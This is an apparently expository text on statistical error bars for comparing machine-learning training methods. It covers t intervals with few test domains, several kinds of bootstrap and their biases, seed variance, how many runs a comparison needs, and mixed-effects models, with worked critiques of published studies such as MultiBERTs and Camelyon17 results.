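*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses results from one test hospital to support a broad conclusion about its training method, Fish. On Camelyon17, Fish beat the best alternative by 6 points over ten seeds. Fish's accuracy fell by only 3 points between the validation and test hospitals, compared with 11 to 27 for the other methods. The paper presents this as further evidence that Fish relies on features that hold across domains. Ten seeds protect against a lucky run, but Fish may suit this particular hospital. The paper also notes that WILDS uses this hospital for testing because it was the hardest, so it isn't a random draw from all hospitals.

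With several domains, the natural approach is to calculate the gap between two runs, or two methods, on each domain and treat the $K$ gaps as $K$ observations. If their mean is $\bar g$ and their standard deviation is $s$, the 95% interval is

$$\bar g \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K}$$

The gaps' deviations from their own mean always add up to zero, so only $K-1$ of them can vary freely. This is why $t$ has $K-1$ degrees of freedom, and its critical value grows rapidly as $K$ gets small:

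| Domains | Critical $t$ | Margin of error | False positives with basic cluster-robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 $s$ | 40% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 $s$ | 25% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 $s$ | 19% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.0 $s$ | 13% |
| 48 | 2.0 | 0.3 $s$ | 6% |

The last column assumes normally distributed gaps and a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate. Basic cluster-robust standard errors fail with few domains for two reasons. They divide the sum of squared deviations by $K$ instead of the unbiased $K-1$, which halves the estimated variance when there are two domains. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also assumes the standard error is known exactly, but two or three gaps can be close together by luck, which makes the estimated standard error too small.

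Suppose one run beats another by 3.0 points at one hospital and 3.4 at a second. The basic cluster-robust interval for the average lead is 2.9 to 3.5 points, which looks precise, but the $t$ interval is much wider, from 0.7 to 5.7 points.

Even the $t$ interval can give odd results. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compares specialised training algorithms with larger pretrained models on the four DomainBed datasets. Each dataset is treated here as one observation. The best algorithm for each dataset beat ordinary training by 1.0, 2.0, 1.1 and 1.1 points, and the best larger model beat the best algorithm by 7.7, 22.7, 18.3 and 4.7 points.

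The interval for the average gain from algorithms is 0.6 to 2.0 points. The average gain from larger models is much bigger, but its interval, −0.2 to 26.9 points, includes zero. This gain varies so much between datasets that four are too few to determine the average for others of the same kind. Both intervals are also too favourable because Naganuma and colleagues compare the best of many candidates, and selecting the best inflates the gains.

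A sign test counts only which side wins on each domain, so it doesn't assume normality. With four domains, one side or the other wins all four by chance one time in eight. The test needs at least six domains to reach the 5% level, and with exactly six, the same side must win on all of them.

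## Bootstrap methods and what each one resamples

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws items at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the result on the new set. It repeats this process a thousand times or more and uses the variation among the results to estimate how much the result would vary across new samples.

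A table of runs and test examples has several kinds of item to redraw, and each choice gives an error bar for a different claim:

| Redrawn | Held fixed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Examples | How would new runs do on these exact examples? |
| Examples | Runs | How would these runs do on new examples of the same kind? |
| Runs and examples | Neither | How would new runs do on new examples of the same kind? |
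| Clusters or domains | Runs | How would these runs do on new templates, hospitals or kinds of shift? |

Only redrawing whole domains covers a new kind of shift. None of these methods redraws the training data, which would require retraining.

### Redrawing examples

To compare two runs, the bootstrap repeatedly draws $n$ test examples with replacement and calculates the gap between the runs on each draw. Both runs must be scored on the same draw so that the effect of example difficulty they share cancels. If, out of 1,000 examples, run A alone is right on 60 and run B alone is right on 40, the gap has a bootstrap standard error of 1.0 percentage points, the same as in McNemar's test.

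For the accuracy of one run, this method reproduces the binomial formula. It is more useful for measures such as AUC, which have no equally simple formula.

A bootstrap interval computed by resampling test items does not include the variation from retraining. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) states this limitation. Its decoders all used seed 42, and its intervals come from redrawing 900 test items, so a decoder retrained with another seed could score outside those intervals. *Axis-LoRA* (2026) averages each search query's gain over four seeds before redrawing the queries. Averaging makes the estimate steadier, but the interval still applies only to those four seeds.

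### A second copy of the sampling noise

Bootstrapping the test examples overestimates the spread across runs if we calculate the variance across runs on each redraw and average the results. The observed scores already contain sampling noise, and redrawing the examples adds it again.

Let $w_i$ be the number of times example $i$ appears in a resample. The variance across runs is then

$$V^* = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

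Over many resamples, $w_iw_j$ averages $1 - 1/n$ for two different examples and $2 - 1/n$ for an example paired with itself. Each example's own variance therefore counts about twice, and the average is

$$\mathrm{E}[V^*] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)V + D$$

where $V$ is the observed variance and $D$ the independent-errors baseline. Since $V$ is roughly the excess variance plus $D$, the bootstrap average is roughly the excess variance plus $2D$.

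The invented table of three runs and eight examples shows how this works:

| Examples used | Run A | Run B | Run C | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 (original) | 87.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.0625 |
| 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 8 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% | 0.0677 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 87.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.0365 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 | 100% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.2031 |
| Average over all possible resamples | 87.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.0807 |

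The average variance across bootstrap resamples is higher than the observed variance, even though each run's average accuracy is unchanged. Subtracting the bootstrap average from twice the observed variance corrects for this. The result is $2 \times 0.0625 - 0.0807 = 0.0443$, close to the excess variance of 0.0417 from the exact formula. The small difference comes from the $1/n$ term and disappears on larger test sets.

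Computing $V - D$ gives this number directly, so no bootstrap is needed. The correction is mainly useful when a study reports only the observed spread and a bootstrap average.

The error is largest when runs hardly differ in true accuracy. For Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the bootstrap would raise the spread in test accuracy from 0.149 points to about 0.21, even though the estimated spread in true accuracy is only 0.033. On HANS, where nearly all the variance comes from covariance between examples, the second copy of the noise makes almost no difference.

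Calculating the excess variance inside each resample does not fix the problem either. The average of those estimates is exactly $V$, so on average the calculation removes no noise. This happens because a resample contains copies of the same example, which inflate the estimate just as the duplicated CIFAR-10 images did. Leaving pairs of copies out of the calculation avoids this.

### Test-set intervals beside retrained networks

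A narrow interval from one trained network doesn't show how a network trained with another seed would perform. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, compared variation from test-set sampling with variation between seeds. They tested nine methods on classifying the sentiment of financial news, detecting fake news and answering yes-or-no questions, though not every method on every task. For each combination of method and task they tested, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the test results and separately trained with 100 random seeds.

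These are some of the standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Model | Redrawn test examples | New training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Random forest | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Sentiment | XLNet | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| Fake news | BERT | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | BART | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | T5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Yuan and Zobel conclude that the large variation between seeds comes from unstable training, not from the test data. This holds for most of the transformers in the table (BERT, XLNet, BART and T5). The comparison understates the effect of training, because the bootstrap figure for one network includes differences in difficulty between test examples that all runs share. T5's seeds probably differ in true accuracy by at least $\sqrt{1.6^2 - 1.2^2}$, or about 1 point, even though T5 looks stable.

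BART's results look like a mixture of two kinds of run. If half the runs answered "yes" every time and were right on about 60% of questions, while the other half were right on about 80%, the average accuracy would be 70% with a standard deviation of about 10 points. This matches the reported figures, and the mixture also reproduces the reported average precision, recall and F1.

The network that Yuan and Zobel bootstrapped had 60% accuracy, so it was evidently one of the failures. Its bootstrap standard deviation of 1.4 points does not show that a network trained with a different seed might score 20 points higher.

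The fake-news results are harder to interpret. BERT's accuracy varied less between seeds than between bootstrap samples, but its average recall over the two classes was 52%, barely above the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer. Networks that have learned so little can have similar accuracies even if training is unreliable. RoBERTa, another transformer, scored 67% in the bootstrap experiment but averaged 52% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The gap is probably because the two experiments used different data or settings. All three tasks use ordinary test data, so the study doesn't show how the comparison would change under a shift.

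*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which trains sentence models for ancient languages, makes a similar comparison with three seeds. Its standard deviations between seeds, 0.013 to 0.029 depending on the measure, are of the same order as the half-widths of its bootstrap intervals, and it calls the two kinds of variability comparable. But the half-width of a 95% interval is about two standard deviations, so if a seed standard deviation equals that half-width, retraining contributes about four times as much variance as redrawing sentences.

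### Redrawing runs and examples together

To estimate how a recipe's average accuracy would vary with new runs and new examples, the pigeonhole bootstrap resamples runs and examples independently, with replacement, and uses the drawn runs' answers to the drawn examples. If a run is drawn twice and an example three times, that run's answer to that example counts six times. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this method for tables such as customers' ratings of films, where both the customers and the films are treated as random samples.

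For $R$ runs and $n$ examples, the average accuracy has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rn}$$

The three terms come from the run component, differences in difficulty between examples, and the residual. Owen shows that the joint bootstrap estimates the first two terms about correctly in large tables but triples the residual term.

Redrawing both runs and examples counts the residual three times. Each run's average contains some of the residual, so redrawing runs counts it once. Each example's average does too, so redrawing examples counts it again. Redrawing both also changes which individual answers appear together, which adds a third copy. With a large test set, Owen's formulas give an exact factor of $3 - 2/R$ for $R$ runs, which is 2.8 for ten runs and 2.3 for three.

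For most averages, the joint bootstrap overstates the standard error only slightly. With ten of Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the standard error of average accuracy should be about 0.184 points, and the joint bootstrap would give 0.194. Treating all 100,000 answers as independent would give only 0.073, which is a much larger error.

The extra residual matters more when comparing two recipes on the same examples, because the difficulty shared by both recipes cancels in the difference. Suppose two recipes produce equally good networks like Jordan's, and the same images are hard for both. With ten runs of each recipe, the standard error of the gap should be about 0.066 points, but the joint bootstrap would give 0.109. A gap of 0.15 points would be 2.3 standard errors from zero using the correct value, but only 1.4 using the bootstrap value.

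Owen reports that McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such an average, even in a complete table with equal variances. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) proves that joint resampling works for large tables under broad conditions, but notes that its intervals may be invalid if the entries are independent, which is the case when only the residual remains.

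Combining several bootstraps can still remove the bias. Owen suggests subtracting twice the variance from a bootstrap that redraws single answers, though the result can be negative. Another combination uses the variance $S_r$ from redrawing runs alone, $S_x$ from redrawing examples alone and $S_b$ from redrawing both. In a large complete table, the first two each contain one copy of the residual term and the joint version contains three, so

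$$2(S_r + S_x) - S_b$$

contains one copy of everything. Owen notes that an interval slightly too wide may be preferable to such a correction.

Some tests have more than two factors to resample, such as runs, photographs and types of corruption in a test on corrupted photographs. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) studies a bootstrap for such data that resamples each factor independently.

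### The MultiBERTs

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, brought joint resampling to language models. They pretrained BERT from scratch with 25 seeds, and released the models together with a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap:

1. Draw 25 pretraining seeds with replacement.
2. Draw a new test set of the original size, also with replacement.
3. Score each drawn model on the drawn examples, averaging over its fine-tuning runs if it has several.
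4. Average the scores over the drawn seeds.
5. Repeat, typically 1,000 times.

To test an improvement to the same 25 models, the program uses the same draws of seeds and examples before and after the change. To compare two separately trained groups, it draws seeds independently for each group but uses the same draws of examples for both. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the improvement is negative.

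Their main application measures gender bias in models that decide which person a pronoun refers to. For 60 occupations, they correlated each model's tendency to link the job with one gender with the actual share of women and men in it. They then compared two treatments that swap gendered pronouns in the pretraining text. One continued pretraining the existing 25 models on the altered text and the other pretrained 25 new ones on it. Pretraining from scratch appeared to lower the bias correlation further, but the strength of the evidence depended on what they redrew:

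| Redrawn | Difference in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Sellam and colleagues conclude that ignoring either source can lead to overconfidence. Redrawing seeds alone is a clear example, because it treats these 60 occupations as the only ones that matter. But the rise from 0.053 to 0.132 may come largely from the extra copies of the residual. Converting the p-values to standard errors gives roughly 0.027, 0.041 and 0.057, and combining these as above gives a standard error of about 0.040 and a p-value near 0.06. This is only a rough check, since a correlation isn't a simple average and 1,000 repeats leave some error in each p-value.

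They also used resampling to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the later training of the pronoun classifier. Each pretrained model had five classifiers, and the averages for each model's five had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they drew sets of five classifiers from the whole pool, ignoring which model each belonged to, the standard deviation of the averages was 0.05. So most of the variation between the models' averages came from pretraining.

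Sellam and colleagues did not apply the Multi-Bootstrap to HANS, but they compared the models' answers on it. On the sentences where the correct answer is "non-entailment", two fine-tuned models agreed 88.3% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 81.9% if they didn't. On MNLI the figures were 93.6% and 90.1%. Accuracy on those HANS sentences varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

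HANS has 15,000 such sentences. With 18.1% disagreement, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, and the scores of 25 equally good models would typically span about 1 point. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the range. Resampling individual sentences would give too narrow an interval for new sentence types, because the sentences come from only 15 templates.

### Redrawing whole clusters

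To estimate how much results would vary with new templates, the bootstrap draws templates with replacement and keeps every sentence from each template it draws. The same method works for patients or hospitals. *Axis-LoRA* averages over four benchmarks but resamples queries only within each one, so its intervals apply to new queries from those four benchmarks but not to a new benchmark.

Redrawing clusters also adds a second copy of noise to the spread, in this case noise from the choice of clusters. The same derivation applies, with $G$ clusters in place of $n$ examples. McCoy and colleagues tested their 100 BERT runs on five word-overlap templates, and the observed standard deviation was 12 points. Redrawing whole templates would raise it to about 12.5 on average, and the correction, including the $1/G$ terms, recovers the earlier estimate of 11 points for the run component.

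Redrawing single sentences would leave the spread at almost exactly 12 points. This would show only that 1,000 sentences per template are plenty, not that the result is very precise.

### Too little to redraw

A bootstrap can only resample the data it has, so it fails when there are too few runs or clusters. With three runs, one resample in 27 consists entirely of the lowest-scoring run and one in 27 of the highest. The usual 95% interval for average accuracy cuts off only 2.5% of the resamples at each end, which is less than one in 27, so it extends from the lowest score to the highest. For scores with a symmetric distribution, that range contains the true average only about 75% of the time.

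For the three Greek-language runs that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained, the bootstrap interval would be 68.7% to 76.4%. An interval based on the $t$ distribution is wider, at about 63% to 85%. Using a million resamples instead of 1,000 would not help.

With only five runs, a bootstrap p-value can also be too small. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT after one and two million pretraining steps, using the five seeds for which they had both versions. Average MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a reported p-value below 0.001. But if all five seeds improved, no resample of seeds could show a decline on the original test set. A sign test on five seeds can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. The improvement may well be real, but five seeds can't justify a p-value below 0.001 without further assumptions. Sellam and colleagues' proof that the Multi-Bootstrap works assumes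 that the numbers of seeds and examples both grow large.

Having few clusters causes the same problem. About a third of resamples of the five word-overlap templates would leave out the passive template, the only one on which the BERT runs barely differed. If one run leads another by 3.0 points at one hospital and 3.4 at a second, the bootstrap interval for the average lead would be 3.0 to 3.4, far narrower than the $t$ interval of 0.7 to 5.7. With only one hospital, as in the Camelyon17 test set, every resample is the same, so the interval has zero width.

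The bootstrap is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, even with hundreds of examples, because there are too few correct answers or too few errors to resample. If a run gets all 300 examples right, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. If it gets one wrong, 37% of resamples leave out that error, and the bootstrap interval runs from 99.0% to 100%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 98.2%. On the HANS passives, some BERT runs got every sentence wrong. Resampling sentences would give those runs an interval of exactly 0%, as if they could never get a passive right.

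## How many runs a comparison between training methods needs

Suppose two training methods each have a spread of 1 point across runs, and one is truly 1 point better on average. A researcher would need about 21 runs of each to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the true gap were 2 points, about six runs of each would be enough.

These figures come from the variance of the gap between two averages of $R$ runs, which is $2s^2/R$ for a spread of $s$. At the 5% significance level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 90% of the time, the true gap $\Delta$ has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger. Solving for $R$ gives

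$$R = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 21\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their three Greek-language runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. It gave 11 runs per recipe for the largest effect they had measured, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they had the resources to do.

### How well a few runs measure the spread

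The formula depends on the spread, and three runs barely determine it. For normally distributed accuracies with true standard deviation $\sigma$, the quantity $(R-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. Solving for $\sigma$ at the 2.5% and 97.5% points gives a 95% interval. The last two columns apply it to an estimate of 4.4 points:

| Runs | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for an estimate of 4.4 points | Runs per method to detect a 6.3-point gap |
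|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 27.7 | 3 to 405 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 12.6 | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 3.0 to 8.0 | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.3 to 6.4 | 6 to 22 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 3.7 to 5.5 | 8 to 16 |

A spread of 27.7 points isn't realistic for accuracies around 75%, but even a spread of 10 points would raise the number of runs needed from 11 to 53. Three pilot runs are therefore a poor basis for planning a larger experiment, and ten are much better.

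The intervals also assume normality, which is doubtful when a training method occasionally fails. If one run in ten fails badly, three runs have a 73% chance of including no failure, in which case the spread will look small. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Three seeds on ImageNet-R

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* compares versions of a network that processes several crops of each photograph. In single runs on 3,000 ImageNet-R images, one version's accuracy was 0.27 percentage points higher than another's, a difference of eight images. In a separate experiment with three seeds per version, the average gap between the two was 0.03 points, or one image, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +1.7. As stated in the paper, this does not establish that the two versions perform equally well.

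The interval comes from pairing runs with the same seed, which leaves only three gaps, too few for a narrow $t$ interval. Pairing also did not reduce the noise. The interval implies that the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.71 points, but unrelated scores with the same spreads would have given about 0.53. An unpaired analysis would have given an interval of about −0.9 to +0.8, half as wide.

On photographs of birds, pairing helped enormously. One version started from the trained weights of another and then trained further. It gained 0.44 points on average, and the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.02 points across three seeds. The paired interval is 0.39 to 0.49, compared with 0.02 to 0.86 for an unpaired analysis. Good and bad luck in the first stage of training probably carried over to the second, so it cancelled in the difference. (Some of the gain may simply come from the extra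 training.)

Giving two methods the same seed number helps only if their runs then share something that affects the score. Researchers should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing which gives the narrower interval.

### More runs or more test examples?

A method's average score over $R$ runs and $n$ examples has the three-part variance given earlier, from differences between runs, differences in difficulty and the residual:

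$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Rn}$$

When two methods share a test set, any difficulty common to both cancels. What remains is the variance $\sigma_g^2$ of the per-example gap, meaning the share of method A's runs that would get an example right minus the same share for method B. If the methods have similar run and residual variances, the gap between their averages has variance

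$$\frac{2\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Rn}$$

Here is an invented comparison on 2,000 photographs from a new type of camera. Method A averages 72% over five runs and method B averages 70%. True accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs of either method. Two runs of the same method have a discordance rate of 20%, so $\sigma_e^2$ is about half of that, or 0.10. The per-example gap has a standard deviation of 0.30. In squared percentage points, the three terms are:

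| Runs per method | Photographs | Run term | Example term | Residual term | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.86 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

With five runs and 2,000 photographs, the 2-point gap is 1.95 standard errors, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. Doubling the runs would help about as much as doubling the photographs. Training 100 networks per method would still leave a standard error of 0.69 points, because every network would be tested on the same 2,000 photographs.

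Doubling the runs halves the first and third terms, and doubling the examples halves the second and third. The residual benefits equally from both, so the choice depends only on the other two terms. More runs help more if

$$\frac{2\sigma_a^2}{R} > \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n}$$

In this example, the two sides are equal at about 4.4 runs per method. Cost also matters, since a labelled photograph may be much cheaper than a training run. Increasing the number of runs by 1% raises the training bill by 1% and reduces the first and third terms by about 1%. A good budget therefore divides spending between runs and photographs in proportion to the variance each can reduce.

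These figures assume independent photographs and apply only to this type of camera.

### Two partial standard errors

Researchers usually calculate one of two standard errors, and each leaves out a term.

A $t$-test on the run scores estimates the variance of the difference between the two methods' means as $2V/R$, where $V$ is the observed variance for each method. This estimate includes both the run variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the residual noise, and it is 0.60 in the example. The test's result applies to new runs scored on the same photographs.

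The other standard error is the standard deviation of the per-example gaps across the test set, divided by $\sqrt n$. Miller recommends this paired formula for comparing language models, and Mandujano Reyes points out that for two models it is equivalent to a repeated-measures analysis of variance. Its square covers the example and residual terms, which total 0.65 here. This standard error describes how the same networks would compare on new photographs.

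Adding the two gives 1.25 instead of the correct 1.05 because it counts the residual twice. Using the excess variance in place of $V$ fixes this.

### Seed variance in medical imaging

Sanchez and colleagues face this double-counting problem when they add seed variance to the error bars of published comparisons. They extend a model by Christodoulou and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers in medical imaging had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong method as better.

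Segmentation means outlining something in an image, such as a tumour. A common measure is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. If the per-case scores of two methods have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ and correlation $r$, Sanchez and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2rs_As_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2$$

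where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds. For classification, they get a similar effect by drawing each method's accuracy from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\delta$ before simulating the comparison.

They set $s$ to 0.197, $r$ to 0.67 and $\delta$ to 0.01. On 97 test cases, one method must then lead by 0.036 to bring the chance of a wrong ranking below 5%. Without the seed terms, 0.027 would be enough. For classification, they find that with fewer than 300 cases and a seed spread of 1 point, a 6-point lead still carries more than a 5% risk of a wrong ranking.

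How much sampling noise their $\delta$ contains depends on how strongly the scores of two runs of the same recipe agree case by case. If that correlation is $\rho$, the noise in a run's average score on $n$ cases has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

One of their sources measured a spread of about 0.01 for brain tumours, on 97 cases. With $s = 0.197$, test-set sampling noise would account for the whole spread if $\rho$ were 0.75 and for a fifth of its variance if $\rho$ were 0.95. Runs of one recipe probably agree more closely than two different methods do, so $\rho$ should be above 0.67, but it can't be calculated from only a total score for each run. The value of $s$ may also be different for these tumours, since 0.197 is a general value that Sanchez and colleagues fitted to earlier results.

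The mistake matters most when someone applies $\delta$ from a small test set to a large one. On 10,000 cases, $\delta = 0.01$ implies a required lead of 0.023. The correct lead is 0.021 if a fifth of the variance behind $\delta$ was noise, but only 0.003 if all of it was. Anyone with the per-case scores of several runs could find out which is closer.

If a researcher trains each method $R$ times instead of once, the seed terms become $\delta_A^2/R$ and $\delta_B^2/R$.

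### Which sources of randomness to vary

Seeds are only one reason a repeated experiment gives a different result. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the effect of several sources of variation on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in photographs, judging sentiment, recognising entailment and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source.

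Redrawing the data had the largest effect, and the order of the training examples mattered about as much as the starting weights. Across 20 repeats of the hyperparameter search with each of three search methods, the search caused about as much variance on average as the starting weights. Even with every seed fixed, the image-segmentation networks still varied from run to run.

The hyperparameter search is easy to overlook because most researchers do it once and reuse the settings. If the search happens to pick an unusually good learning rate, all of a method's runs benefit. The $k$ runs are then correlated, and their average has variance

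$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one result and $\rho$ the average correlation between results. The factor in brackets is the design effect from cluster sampling, with runs that share a search forming one cluster. However large $k$ becomes, the variance never drops below $\rho\sigma^2$, so the average is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent runs.

When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, 100 runs gave no more information than about two independent repetitions of the whole experiment. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search gave much more, on some tasks nearly as much as 100 repetitions. It also took only 21 hours, compared with 1,070 for the full procedure, which runs a new search each time. They therefore recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible.

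This is good advice for comparing methods, but not for measuring the effect of the seed, because if the training sample, hyperparameters and seed all change together, the resulting variance can't be attributed to any one of them. The advice to use several random divisions of the data also needs adapting for shifted tests, because swapping examples between the training set and a shifted test set would remove the shift. Researchers can still redraw the training examples.

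Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing the two methods on the same data divisions and seeds. (Their appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired gap as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$. It should be $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$, so the benefit of pairing is smaller than their formula implies.)

### How often one method beats the other

Instead of comparing averages, Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating $P(A > B)$, the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B. They treat 0.75 as the level at which an improvement becomes meaningful. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. To have a 95% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level, they calculate that each method needs

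$$\frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{6\,(0.75 - 0.5)^2} \approx 29 \text{ runs}$$

In simulations with 50 runs of each method, this criterion had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75%. Requiring a large gap between the averages missed about 90%, which is unsurprising because the required gap was two standard deviations, twice the size of the improvement to be detected.

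Their rule requires the interval for $P(A > B)$ to have a lower end above 0.5 and an upper end above 0.75. With the recommended 29 paired runs, any result that meets the first condition also meets the second. Winning 20 of the 29 is just enough to bring the lower end above 0.5, and the upper end is then already about 0.86. The second condition only starts to exclude results at around 60 runs, so with fewer runs the rule is an ordinary significance test.

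$P(A > B)$ also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose method A is truly 1 point better on average, and each method's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across runs. On an unlimited test set, A would win 92% of the time. If a small test set adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to each measured accuracy, A would win only 74% of the time. The same improvement would therefore be meaningful on one test set and not on another. Shifted test sets are often small, so it is sensible to also report the excess variance and the average gap.

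### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can estimate both the gap between two methods and the variance components. The gap is a *fixed effect*, while seeds and test examples are *random effects*, which the model treats as samples from larger populations.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, apply this approach to a method for fine-tuning BART to summarise news articles. They fit one model in which both methods have the same average score and another in which the averages can differ, both with a random effect for each article. They then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the second model fits significantly better.

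The measure was ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. The best run of the new method scored 21.44, compared with 21.13 for the best run of ordinary fine-tuning. But when Hagmann and colleagues included all 30 runs of the new method, covering three regularisation strengths, two types of noise and five seeds, its average was 19.64, compared with 21.26 for ordinary fine-tuning. Both differences had p-values below 0.0001.

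They then split the variance in the new method's scores:

| Source | Variance (scores from 0 to 1) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Article being summarised | 0.00992 | 62.7% |
| Regularisation strength | 0.00131 | 8.3% |
| Seed | 0.00008 | 0.5% |
| Type of noise | 0.00003 | 0.2% |
| Residual | 0.00449 | 28.3% |

Hagmann and colleagues call the seed's contribution negligible, which is true as a share of the variance in a single summary's score. But papers compare averages over thousands of summaries, and averaging shrinks the residual variance without affecting the seed component. With 10,000 summaries, the residual variance in a run's average falls to 0.0000004, and the seed accounts for over 99% of the variance between runs with the same settings.

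A seed variance of 0.00008 should not be called negligible, even as a rough estimate. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.9 ROUGE points, nearly three times the new method's apparent gain of 0.31. The estimate is rough because there were only five seeds and the model has no separate term for each trained network, so some of the variance may belong to particular combinations of seed and settings.

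The likelihood-ratio test has a related weakness because its two models include a random effect for the article but none for the run. If a seed raises every score by a point, the test counts that shift as thousands of independent observations. The tiny p-values therefore apply only to new articles summarised by these same networks. A claim about new training runs would need a random effect for the run, and having only five seeds would then limit the precision, however many articles there were.

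Hagmann and colleagues also calculate a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between test examples. They get 0.63, which they describe as moderate. For right-or-wrong answers from equally accurate runs, this coefficient equals the chance-corrected agreement $\kappa$. A high value means that runs tend to score poorly on the same examples, but their average scores may still differ.

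### Error bars for language models

Language model evaluations often start from Miller's paired and clustered standard errors and Wang's separation of question noise from answer noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites both, along with a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so correct error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. The *evalci* library can run paired comparisons on item-level results.

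*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. It compares simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, a kind of mixed-effects model suited to right-or-wrong answers.

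Most of this advice is for evaluating an existing model, and using it to compare training methods can be badly misleading.

For example, *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on training sets of four sizes. With seed 42, the error rate appeared to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew. One step showed a drop of 1.0 point, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0 computed from the test items, which excludes zero. The trend disappeared after retraining with three new seeds, with average error rates at the four sizes all between 3.97% and 4.07%.

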